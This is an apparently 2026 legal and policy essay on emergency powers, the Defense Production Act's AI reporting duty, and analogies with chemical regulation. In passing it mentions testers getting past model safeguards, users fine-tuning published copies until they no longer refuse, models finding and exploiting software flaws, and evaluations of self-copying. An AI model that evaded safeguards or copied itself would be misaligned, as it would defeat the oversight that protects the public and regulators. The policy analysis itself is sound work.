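AI is already part of at least two declared emergencies, in both cases because of what foreigners might do with it. In August 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14105 declared an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" (in practice, China) in technologies important to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber abilities. The order led to restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology.

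On August 3, 2026, Trump continued that emergency for another year. His notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency*, does not name AI, but it justifies the continuation partly because these countries "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" American investments. The president thus treated the ability to do harm as part of the emergency, along with harm already under way.

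The other case is the cyber emergency that President Barack Obama declared in 2015 in Executive Order 13694, which Biden later used as the basis for his record-keeping rule for cloud companies. Since IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat, Biden had to connect AI models to the threat Obama had declared. In his letter to Congress, Biden wrote that malicious hacking was still an unusual and extraordinary threat, and that the record-keeping responded to it and to "developments in associated technologies". On this reading, the emergency was the hacking, and a powerful model was a tool that foreign hackers might build on rented American computers.

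A later president could do the same with newer models, since Trump continued the 2015 emergency in March 2026. But the activity being regulated has to be believably connected to the emergency. An emergency about foreign hacking covers foreign hackers who rent American computers, but not an American company that trains a model for American customers. The 2023 order based the developers' reporting duty on the Defense Production Act instead, without an emergency declaration.

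A closer parallel to a potential capability is the emergency Trump declared on August 26, 2026, over foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid. According to Raw Story's *Trump declares national emergency over 'extraordinary' threat in America's power grid* (2026), the White House warned that the equipment could leave the system vulnerable to sabotage. Trump had declared an earlier emergency about the grid in May 2020. Biden suspended that order for 90 days in January 2021, and the Brennan Center found no sign that anyone ever formally ended or continued the emergency.

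These declarations make it hard to argue that American law rules out an emergency based on what could happen, because presidents have declared such emergencies repeatedly. A critic can answer that this only shows how loosely presidents use the word, and the grid emergency, which nobody renewed or ended, supports that view. The cases also involve foreign governments or hackers with a motive to attack. A test showing that an American model can write exploits does not identify an attacker, so a claim of danger based on it is less specific.

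### How long emergencies last

The Brennan Center lists 91 national emergency declarations between November 1979 and June 2026. Judging from its notes on each, roughly 50 were still in force. President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest of these on November 14, 1979, in response to the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages came home in 1981, but Trump renewed the emergency again in November 2025.

Casey and colleagues found that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade, and that 39 of the 69 declared by January 2024 were still in effect. Congress had never tried to end one until 2023. Some experts cited in their report think the annual renewal has become a formality. The Brennan Center noticed that one emergency over Iranian oil lapsed for two months in 2018 because one president had renewed it early and the next renewed it on the usual date.

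Emergency declarations have also become more frequent. Presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of Trump's second term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term, and Goitein counted a record nine in its first eight months.

This record is a reason to be careful about an emergency based on AI capabilities. A model will still have the same capability next year, and newer models can do more, so a president could always find grounds for another renewal. Presidents' reluctance to give up power is only part of why existing emergencies have lasted so long. Most of these emergencies support sanctions, and Casey and colleagues point out that Congress has often told presidents to use IEEPA for that purpose. An AI emergency that restricted American companies would have no such history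 of approval.

### What the tariff ruling changed

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs, some of them to address trade deficits. His administration argued that courts could not review whether an emergency existed. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs without ruling on that argument.

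The Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) on the scope of the powers that IEEPA grants. The law lets a president "regulate" imports, and the government argued that this included taxing them. The majority disagreed because the relevant clause contains nine verbs, among them "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties, and because lawyers don't ordinarily use "regulate" to mean "tax". The ruling therefore limits what a president can do after declaring an emergency, but does not address what counts as one. Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency the following month, although he could no longer use it to collect tariffs.

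Chief Justice John Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined. He relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear permission from Congress before they accept that it gave away a power of great economic or political importance. He rejected the government's request for an exception for emergency laws, quoting a 1952 opinion's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years.

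Three justices in the majority thought the law's ordinary meaning was enough without the doctrine. The three dissenters thought IEEPA did authorize tariffs and that the doctrine should not extend to foreign affairs laws like it. Roberts's view of emergency statutes is therefore not binding, though the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) says the opinions may show how the justices will approach the doctrine in later cases.

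The tariff ruling's effect on AI depends on what a president tries to do. Suppose a president declares an emergency over foreign hackers and prohibits American companies from selling them access to a certain model. "Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs and the customers are foreign, so the ruling is not much of an obstacle. Suppose instead that the president requires every American developer to get a license before releasing any advanced model, even at home. The requirement of a foreign interest would then be an obstacle. The order would also be a new and very large use of an old law, which is what made Roberts suspicious of the tariffs.

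### Three dams

Statutes don't settle whether a dangerous capability is like an emergency, even though they can settle which powers a president has. Dams are a useful comparison because people already have firm views about when a dam is an emergency.

In the first valley, engineers find water coming through a crack in the dam above a town. In the second, the dam is intact, but forecasters expect a storm in three days that may bring more water than the dam can hold. In the third, nobody has found anything wrong, but the law requires engineers to inspect every dam above a certain height.

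A crack in a dam is an emergency by anyone's standard, and a dam inspection is not, though nobody would cancel the inspection for that reason. A storm is harder to classify. Suppose it creates a 10% chance that the dam will fail, a failure would cost $2 billion, and lowering the reservoir would waste $20 million worth of water. The expected loss is $200 million, ten times the cost of the precaution, so someone should lower the reservoir. If the dam's operator is willing and already has the authority, she can open the gates without emergency powers. Those powers become necessary only if she refuses, or if the usual procedure for overruling her takes a month.

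The case for treating a capability as an emergency is strongest for hacking. Software that hospitals and power companies use every day already contains flaws, and a capable model reveals how many there are. Anthropic credited Mythos with finding thousands. Once attackers have a comparable model, they could exploit any flaw that nobody has repaired, and defenders may have days to fix it. The case is strong if thieves have copied a model's weights or criminals are already using the model. It is weak if the capability sits behind working safeguards, because a capability does no damage until somebody uses it or the model acts on it.

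**The case for the storm comparison** is that officials often know more than that an ability exists. They may know the release date, and that testers have got past the safeguards. They can also expect criminals to try the model, since criminals try most useful tools. Officials can then roughly estimate the chance of harm and take a precaution that would delay the release by a few weeks. But meteorologists have checked their methods against thousands of storms, and nobody has a similar record for mass harm caused with AI. A storm also passes, and the operator can then refill the reservoir, whereas the model keeps its ability. Officials who delayed a release on this reasoning would therefore have to say beforehand what would end the delay, such as repairs to the most exposed software.

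The case for inspection is that if nobody can tell in advance which models are dangerous, it makes sense to look at all the large ones. The 2023 reporting duty worked this way, using computation as the measure of size, as dam inspection rules use height. This argument doesn't depend on an emergency, so denying that one exists doesn't refute it. Its weakness is that if an inspector finds an urgent problem, somebody needs the power to act that day, and a law that provides only for inspections leaves a president searching through statutes like IEEPA that Congress wrote for other purposes.

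Most claims about capabilities are best compared to the inspection, because a capability alone involves no particular attacker or date. Broken safeguards and a release scheduled for next week make the situation more like the storm, and stolen weights or attacks in progress make it more like the crack. The situation with Mythos in April 2026 was probably closest to the storm. Anthropic held back a general release and gave the model to selected private organizations and, after talks with the White House, to the federal government, so that they could take precautions. Anthropic did this voluntarily, so the government needed no emergency power to compel it.

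## Whether a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act needs an emergency

President Biden based the 2023 reporting duty for AI developers on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Critics objected that Congress wrote the DPA for emergencies and that AI was not an emergency. If they are right, a president can require routine reports from AI developers only during an emergency or under a new law.

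### What the Act contains

President Harry Truman signed the DPA in 1950 to expand American industry for the Korean War. Its drafters borrowed from the emergency powers of the Second World War. The act's definition of "national defense" at first covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress has since widened it to include energy production in 1980, after the oil shortages of the 1970s, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure protection after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

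The Act's powers are now in three titles, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes.

| Title | What it lets the president do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Make companies accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other orders | Speeding up vaccine production during the pandemic |
| III | Pay companies to expand production, through loans, purchases or subsidies | Increasing the supply of natural gas in 2026 |
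| VII | Collect information and approve voluntary agreements between companies, among other things | The 2023 reporting duty for AI developers |

Biden relied on section 705, in Title VII, which does not require an emergency. It entitles the president to obtain information and reports from any person, and to inspect records, premises and property, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. It also covers information for industry studies, which examine how well American industry could meet defense needs. Anyone who refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, and officials must keep most of what they collect confidential.

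### The critics' argument

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, made the fullest case against the duty. She was then a law student at Yale, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a group that campaigns for smaller government, had made a shorter case three months earlier, when it asked BIS, the Commerce Department bureau, to withdraw its proposed rule. Together, their argument runs like this:

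1. The DPA is a crisis statute.
2. The president may use its information power only for the Act's defense purposes.
3. Those purposes require a specific, identifiable threat.
4. The potential capabilities of AI models are speculative.
5. The reporting duty was therefore unlawful.

The foundation relied mainly on the claim about crises. It called the duty an inappropriate use of emergency powers and argued that AI was not an emergency that could justify using them. Mehra's version is more careful, since she accepts that presidents may use the Act for "foreseeable emergencies" as well as active ones. She thinks a reporting duty could be lawful if the order had a concrete "nexus", or connection, to national defense capabilities, focused on specific, identifiable threats, and used measures that served tangible defense needs.

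### Whether the DPA is a crisis statute

The DPA began as a wartime law, but Congress did not limit it to wartime. Mehra herself quotes a provision that lets the president act so that critical components and technology are available "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". The provision concerns supplies rather than reports, but officials would struggle to secure supplies in peacetime if they could ask about them only in a crisis.

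The rules for Title III also suggest that the Act applies outside emergencies. The president normally has to make a formal finding before the government subsidizes a producer, and a project above $50 million needs an act of Congress. The president can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or to avert a shortage that would severely impair national defense. Congress would have had no reason to relax the rules for emergencies if the whole Act applied only in emergencies.

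Past presidents also used the Act to prepare for a possible war when there was no crisis, as Mehra's own history shows. President Dwight Eisenhower used it to stockpile minerals. President Ronald Reagan used it for research on rare earth mining and to develop fiber optics and microelectronics for weapons systems.

Mehra counts two responses to food-supply problems among the abuses of the Act. In 2020 President Trump designated meat-processing plants as critical infrastructure and directed them to stay open during the pandemic. In 2022, after contamination closed the country's largest baby-formula plant, President Biden ordered suppliers of key ingredients to serve formula makers before other customers. Mehra objects that both problems were confined to one part of the food industry and that people had alternatives, such as other foods and store-brand formula. Even if she is right about that,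 both problems were real and urgent, so if these uses of the Act were improper, it must be because they had too little to do with national defense. AI in 2023 was closer to the opposite case, with an obvious military use but no crisis.

Critics have a respectable complaint that presidents have stretched the law, but Congress did much of the expanding. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention that rests on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The law professor Dan Farber calls it a Korean War measure that seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed control of the economy, though the title of his post, *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber, 2026), shows how far it has moved beyond military needs. Congress has reauthorized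 provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and each time it could have made the information power depend on an emergency. Grabow's complaint is a reason to amend the law, but it gives a court little reason to read in an emergency requirement that the text lacks.

### What the information is for

Mehra is right that section 705 has a limit. The president has wide discretion, but officials must use the section to carry out the Act or to study whether industry can support the national defense. They could ask how a company protects a model that a submarine builder uses, but not whether a bank's model discriminates against loan applicants.

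She argues that Biden's order broke this limit because its aims included labeling AI-generated content, preventing fraud and bias, and protecting workers. Those aims come from the order's opening sections, which concern AI in general, but the reporting duty was much narrower. A court judging the duty would look mainly at what companies had to report and why the government wanted it.

A better argument is that the reports seemed designed to inform future regulation of AI rather than any purchase, subsidy or contract under the DPA. Biden's promise to make companies prove their systems safe gives this some support. But Mehra bases her argument on the phrase about enforcing and administering the Act, even though she also quotes the clause on industry studies. A study of industry doesn't have to lead to a purchase, because it may find that the military's suppliers are in good shape and that the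 government should do nothing.

The same clause answers her objection that AI was not in short supply, given its revenue of more than $214 billion in the year after Biden's order. A country can have plenty of chatbots and still not know whether the few models good enough for military work are reliable, or whether a foreign intelligence service has stolen them. BIS gave similar reasons when it proposed its rule.

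### Whether the threat has to be specific

The argument for requiring an identifiable threat rests mostly on how presidents have used the Act. Mehra cites the mining of rare earth minerals for military equipment and the stockpiling of masks for medical workers during the pandemic. These uses met known needs, and she concludes that an order on AI must also target "specific, demonstrable risks to national defense."

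The statutory definition of national defense is harder to reconcile with the view that a reporting duty needs an emergency. It lists programs and activities rather than threats, among them military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, critical infrastructure protection and emergency preparedness. Stockpiling, for example, is useful because nobody knows which shortage will come first. A court would therefore ask which of these programs the information would serve, and officials can answer that without naming an enemy or a date.

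Two items in the list matter most for dangerous capabilities. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that damage to them would debilitate national security, including the economy and public health. A power grid and the network that controls it both fit that description. Mehra accepts that people now probably think national security includes protecting such networks from cyberattack. If a model can break into a grid's control system, the developer's test results are useful to the officials who protect the grid.

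The term "emergency preparedness" comes from a disaster law, the Stafford Act. It covers preparation for a "hazard", which can be a natural disaster or an accidental or man-caused event, and includes measures such as warning systems and monitoring for the dangers of special weapons. The release of a pathogen made with a model's help would be such an event. Mehra reads "man-caused" as covering deliberate acts such as terrorism and sabotage. This reading helps the government because preparation for terrorism usually starts before anyone knows who the terrorists are.

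Mehra's best evidence on this point is her third example of abuse, Biden's use of the DPA to fund planning for future pandemics. She argues that the Act doesn't broadly authorize agencies to plan for health emergencies that haven't yet emerged. A bill now before Congress would add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense, which suggests that at least some legislators think the current definition may be too narrow. The same doubt doesn't apply to asking about hacking ability, because Congress added critical infrastructure to the definition long ago.

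### How much suspicion a demand for reports requires

Mehra's claim that dangerous capabilities were speculative would have been largely right in 2023. By 2026 it was wrong about hacking, since models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Even if the claim were still right about every danger, officials who do not know whether a danger exists have a reason to ask, and courts have long let agencies ask for information on very little evidence.

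The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 1950, seven months before the DPA became law. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, and a court had enforced the order. The commission then demanded reports on how the companies were complying, and it did not have to show that they were breaking the order. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or because it wants assurance that nobody is violating it. Even if the commission had acted out of "nothing more than official curiosity", he wrote, it had a legitimate right to satisfy itself about corporate behavior.

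Jackson set three conditions for such a demand:

- the inquiry must be within the agency's authority;
- the demand must not be too indefinite;
- the information must be reasonably relevant.

He added that an investigation could be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the matter properly under inquiry, that it exceeded the government's power.

The AI reporting duty does well on definiteness, because it named the models, the clusters and the kinds of test, and fairly well on relevance. But the salt companies were already under an order, while the AI developers had broken no law, and a duty to report every quarter is heavier than a single demand. *Morton Salt* also doesn't settle the most important issue, whether the DPA gave the Commerce Department authority over this inquiry, because it protects only inquiries within an agency's authority. It does show that the government needs no proof of a dangerous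 capability before asking about one, provided that the statute covers the question.

The DPA applies outside crises, and its power to collect information requires a defense purpose but no identified threat, so the critics' conclusion does not follow from their premises. Mehra concedes much of this. She writes that Biden "plausibly derived" his authority from section 705, and she expects that courts would defer to an order making AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She would even let a president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. That would demand more of companies than reporting on tests they had already run.

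### Objections that do not depend on an emergency

A court could reject the emergency argument and still strike down a reporting duty. The most promising way to do so is Mehra's nexus requirement, which says an order must have a clear connection to the purposes of the statute it relies on. She takes it from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. President Bill Clinton had used the Procurement Act, which gives the president broad discretion over federal purchasing, to bar the government from giving large contracts to companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The court emphasized that even broad discretion requires a nexus, and it refused to accept that any order that might save the government money would qualify. But it struck the order down for conflicting with federal labor law, not for lacking a nexus. Mehra reports that courts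 and scholars still treat the case as close to canonical on presidential orders.

Section 705 also depends on what the president thinks "necessary or appropriate", so the comparison is fair. Under a nexus test, some parts of the 2023 reporting duty look much easier to defend legally than others.

| What companies had to report | Defense purpose it could serve | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
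| Training plans and large computing clusters | Knowing who could supply the military with advanced AI | Strong |
| Who holds the weights and how they are protected | Keeping adversaries from stealing or tampering with a supplier's models | Strong |
| Test results on exploiting software flaws | Protecting critical infrastructure | Fairly strong |
| Test results on biological weapons | Homeland security and emergency preparedness | Fair, if officials in those programs use the results |
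| Test results on self-copying | Protecting computer networks | Uncertain, because the route to harm is less clear |
| Test results on using software to influence events | Hard to say without knowing which events | Weak |

A president who wanted the duty to survive would do better to justify each question separately than to rely on the general importance of AI. Mehra is right that it is not enough to claim that less misuse of AI could help the country against its adversaries. Almost any information about a powerful technology might help in that sense.

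*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is less of a threat to the reporting duty than it first appears. During the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would cut off supplies to the troops. The Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him the authority to do so. Mehra cites the case to show that courts don't automatically accept a president's view of his own powers. It also shows that an emergency by itself adds little to those powers, since Truman lost despite the war and the urgent need for steel because no statute authorized the seizure. In the best-known concurring opinion, Justice Jackson, who also wrote *Morton Salt*, said that a president's power is at its greatest when he acts with authorization from Congress. *Youngstown* therefore helps the government if section 705 covers the AI reports. If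 it doesn't, an emergency probably wouldn't have made the reporting duty lawful.

Mehra also thinks the duty might fail under the major questions doctrine, which Chief Justice John Roberts later used against Trump's emergency tariffs. She argues that preparing the reports would be expensive and could delay products. To show political importance, she notes that legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 80 of them. She admits that she has no dollar figures and that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency rules, not presidential orders.

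The political part of this argument is stronger than the economic part. BIS estimated that reporting would take the entire industry 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. The duty also didn't require anyone to get permission before releasing a model. It was new, however, because an open-ended duty to report safety tests on future products differs from an ordinary survey of manufacturers. A court could still decide that requiring companies to answer a questionnaire about AI was a minor matter, even if it considered AI itself one of the most important issues of the time.

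The doctrine would be a much bigger obstacle if a president used section 705 as the first step toward licensing. Suppose officials asked a developer for test results and then told it not to release the model until they were satisfied with its answers. They would be using a power to collect information to claim control over one of the country's most valuable industries. That authority is hard to find in the text, and the history does not support it.

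Mehra suggests that a duty aimed at foreign threats would be safer because courts defer to presidents on foreign affairs. She cites *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travelers from several countries. The tariff decision of February 2026 makes her prediction less certain, because Trump lost even though his tariffs applied to foreign goods and rested on declared emergencies. Explaining the foreign threat would help show a defense purpose, but it probably wouldn't make up for weak statutory language.

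### Reports, access to a model and forced supply

A company can report on a model without giving the government access to it. In May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a system that would give the government "first access" to new models, Ball and Frazier argued that the DPA could not easily support it. Title I covers contracts and Title III covers incentives, so neither obviously lets officials examine an unreleased product. They call Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions that mainly help officials administer the rest of the Act. They say its information power is more commonly understood as a way to find weak points in supply chains by taking testimony and inspecting books, records and property.

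This objection is stronger than the one about emergencies, because it concerns what the government can demand rather than when. Companies have long answered questions in industrial surveys, and a developer that answers questions about its tests is doing the same. But if the developer gave officials access to a model so that they could spend weeks trying to make it attack a simulated network, the officials would be producing new information, using the company's product and perhaps its staff and computers.

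Section 705 might still allow the government to test a model, because it allows the inspection of "property", and model weights are presumably a company's property. The government could argue that the only sensible way to inspect a model is to run it, as an engineer might inspect a pump by switching it on. Ball and Frazier don't work through that argument. They write that compelled vetting would have little direct connection to "a specific, ongoing national defense effort or domestic industrial base consideration", but a model the military already depended on could meet the second half of that description. Even so, a president who tried this would be relying on one word in a section about gathering information. The confidentiality rule would be another obstacle, since the administration wanted to share what it learned so that others could prepare for attacks.

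Title I raises a different problem because it lets the government compel supply. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Officials complained that the company would not provide what they wanted on their terms, and were not asking what the model could do.

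A Title I order fits best with something a company already sells. If Anthropic offers a model to banks and has too little computing power to serve everyone, an order could require it to serve the Pentagon first. It is much less clear that the government can make a company provide a version it doesn't sell to anyone, or abandon conditions it applies to other customers. Commerce's rules for priority orders ordinarily let a supplier refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. The government could reply that a restriction on military use is not a term of sale under those rules, and that national defense should not depend on a vendor's policies.

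The two powers need separate arguments because a mistake under Title I does much more harm. Answering an unnecessary questionnaire takes some staff time, whereas a developer forced to supply a model for a use it considers dangerous can't undo the consequences. The case for requiring an emergency is therefore much stronger for forced supply than for reports, even though Title I doesn't currently generally require one either.

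The threat to compel the supply of a model also makes it harder to deny that reporting is connected to defense. In 2023 a critic could say that frontier models had little to do with military production. A government ready to compel the supply of a model evidently considers it important to national defense. That gives the government an ordinary industrial reason to ask who makes such models, how reliable they are and how well their makers protect them.

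### Whether the Act is still in force

All of this would matter less if the Act had expired, but the annual defense law of December 2025 extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Most of the Act's provisions lapse unless Congress renews them, and Congress has let that happen twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

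Congress extended the Act from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap funding law. The new date appears in section 2004 of the committee text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill kept the extension. The House passed the bill by 370 votes to 48 on September 1 and Trump signed it the next day, according to AACOM's *President Trump Signs Continuing Resolution to Fund Government Through December 11* (2026). The administration was still using the Act after the old deadline. On October 8 the Energy Department (2026) announced plans to provide up to $150 million under Title III for American refineries.

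In early December the Act was days from expiring again. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, expected another temporary funding law, and the White House had reportedly suggested one that would last until March 31. Funding the government does not automatically renew the Act, so Congress would have to include a separate provision, as it did in September. A short lapse might not end the power to collect information, because Section 705 entitles the president to do so while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. But if Titles I and III had expired, a company could argue that little of the Act remained for the information to help administer.

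A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would add to Title I a requirement that officials be addressing a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a possible limit on the whole power to put government orders first. The limit may be narrower, because the requirement would go into a subsection about controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A court might therefore decide that it doesn't apply to an order for one company to serve the Pentagon. On the broader reading,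 a president could not repeat the February threat against Anthropic without such an emergency.

The bill puts no such condition on the information power. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, and raise the fine for breaching confidentiality by the same amount. It would stop the president from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information, but that limit would hardly affect a demand for test results. It would also add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, which would strengthen the government's case for asking developers about biological weapons.

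## What evidence the law requires for different powers

American regulators rarely need an emergency to act on a dangerous product. Congress usually lets them ask questions on little evidence, but requires somewhat more before they can order tests and still more before they can restrict or ban a product. The law on industrial chemicals shows this most clearly because it sets out the different standards together.

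### How the chemicals law grades evidence

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) several powers over chemicals, each with its own trigger. In the Act's original form they were roughly these:

| Power | Finding EPA needed |
|---|---|
| Making companies test a chemical, by one route | Large-scale production, with substantial release or human exposure |
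| Making companies test it, by another route | The chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" |
| Restricting or banning it | It "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk |
| Asking a court to seize it or stop its use at once | An imminent risk of serious or widespread injury |

Only the last of these resembles an emergency power, and even that one needs no declaration by the president.

In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, Chief Judge Patricia Wald (1988) determined how much evidence the word "may" requires. The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that factories use up in making metal soaps and other industrial products. Consumers never touched it, but about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. Animal studies suggested it could damage the liver and cause fetal malformations, and structurally similar chemicals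 had caused cancer in animals. EPA ordered three studies, including a 90-day test for organ damage.

The manufacturers answered that their workers wore gloves, and they paid for a survey to prove it. They also argued that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more probable than not. Wald rejected that standard and held that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that some workers came into contact with the chemical and that it was toxic enough to harm them at that level of exposure. Even a single spill could count as exposure if one dose might do harm. She relied mainly on the structure of the Act. If EPA could already show that a chemical was dangerous, it would have grounds to restrict it and would not need the test.

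Suppose EPA estimates a 20% chance that a chemical is harming workers. Under the manufacturers' reading, EPA could not order a test, and the estimate would stay at 20% until someone volunteered better data. Under Wald's reading, EPA could order the test if it had facts to support the estimate, and the result would raise or lower that 20%.

The standard is low, but officials can fail to meet it. Congress had ruled out "mere conjecture or speculation", and Wald required EPA to identify the facts that made it suspicious. She cited another court's view that the agency could not order tests out of little more than "scientific curiosity". This standard is stricter than the one in *Morton Salt*, in which the Supreme Court was willing to let an agency demand reports out of official curiosity. The difference makes sense because a company ordered to run a 90-day study has to pay for new knowledge rather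 than just hand over what it already knows.

Wald's decision is a less certain guide to how a court would read a new AI law. She held only that EPA's interpretation was reasonable, under a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. A court would now decide for itself what "may present" means. It could still reach the same result, since her argument from the structure of the Act doesn't depend on deference.

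The route based on quantity requires even less evidence. In a 1990 case about another chemical, Judge Garwood of the federal appeals court in New Orleans noted that EPA had not found that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, and did not have to under this route. EPA still had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. This is the closest precedent for rules triggered by the amount of computation.

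Restricting a chemical has been much harder. EPA banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989, at least sixty years after the first published reports of disease, according to the case comment *A "Hard Look" at a Soft Analysis*. Two years later an appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. Rothschild (2024) writes that some agency staff and environmental groups blamed the Act's requirement for a cost-benefit analysis. In 2016 Congress stopped EPA from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. In exchange, Democrats agreed to let federal law override more state controls on chemicals.

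The waste laws contain a power for more urgent cases. The lawyer Barry Trilling (1981) counted 61 federal lawsuits under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, 59 of which used this power and alleged an "imminent and substantial endangerment". His article is mainly about whether an endangerment requires actual harm or whether potential harm is enough. Courts interpreting ordinary statutes were therefore arguing about potential danger long before anyone applied the phrase to AI.

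### Lead and benzene

Two famous cases seem to conflict on how much evidence courts require when an agency goes beyond testing and restricts something.

In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages. The Clean Air Act let it regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. EPA knew that lead was poisonous and that cars released it into the air, but it could not say exactly how much of the lead in people's blood came from cars rather than food or old paint. Lead manufacturers argued that this evidence was not enough, and a panel of three judges agreed. *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, in the Environmental Law Reporter, said the decision demanded "a high quantum of proof".

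In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and narrowly sided with EPA. It read "endanger" to mean a risk of harm, so EPA did not have to wait for proof of harm. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that a less likely harm could justify action if it was more severe. The court observed that agencies like EPA have to work with predictions and conflicting evidence, and sometimes with "little or no evidence at all". They still have to give reasons, and EPA won because it had drawn a reasoned conclusion from several kinds of incomplete evidence.

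Four years later the Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. The Labor Department had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence that benzene was deadly at much higher levels but very little about its effects at 10 parts per million. It relied on a general policy that no exposure to a cause of cancer is safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

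Justice John Paul Stevens, announcing the judgment, wrote that the department first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk, and had to show that this was more likely than not. He did not demand precise numbers. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be significant. Only three justices joined the central part of his opinion. Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had given away too much of its power. Later courts have nevertheless followed the significant-risk requirement.

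The two decisions conflict less than their reputations suggest. The statutes were worded differently, and both courts accepted that officials can act before anyone proves that people have been hurt. The Labor Department erred by assuming a risk at the exposure level it was regulating instead of estimating that risk. Stevens even suggested that the department could require air monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the lowest limit it could justify, to check its assumptions. He was thus willing to let officials gather information at levels where they could not yet impose a limit.

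A government that restricted every model above a certain size because "more capable models are more dangerous" would repeat the mistake in the benzene case. It would be closer to EPA's position on lead if it could show that a particular model had written working exploits in tests, that its safeguards had failed repeatedly, and that the public would have access to it next month. The model would not yet have harmed anyone, but the government would have evidence about the specific model it was restricting.

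### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

A chemical's toxicity at a given dose doesn't change. The 1988 tests on 2-ethylhexanoic acid were done on the same molecule that factories use today. But a test of an AI model covers only one version of it, with the safeguards and tools it had that day. The developer may strengthen a filter the next day. Users may connect the model to software that makes it much better at hacking, or fine-tune a published copy until it no longer refuses anything.

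The two cases also differ in whether people try to defeat the protection. EPA worried about workers spilling the acid by accident, and gloves protect well against spills. A model's safeguards have to withstand people who try to get past them and who share the methods that work. A low failure rate in a test without determined attackers may therefore be weak evidence of what will happen after release.

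The chemicals law is also slow. In May 1984, a federal committee recommended testing the acid. EPA issued its final rule in November 1986, and the companies delivered the last results in June 1988. If regulators took four years to get test results on an AI model they suspected was dangerous, hardly anyone would still be using it by then.

These differences affect what a finding of danger should contain more than how strong it should be. Officials should say which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards and tools, and who would have access to it. If any of these changes substantially, the finding should lapse or the developer should be able to ask for a new test. This can help developers because a model's safeguards, unlike a toxic molecule, can sometimes be fixed within days, and an order based on the old safeguards would then no longer be justified.

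### State laws that require reports

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. The main duties in these laws apply without an emergency or an official finding that a model is dangerous. They depend on the size of the company and how much computation it used for training.

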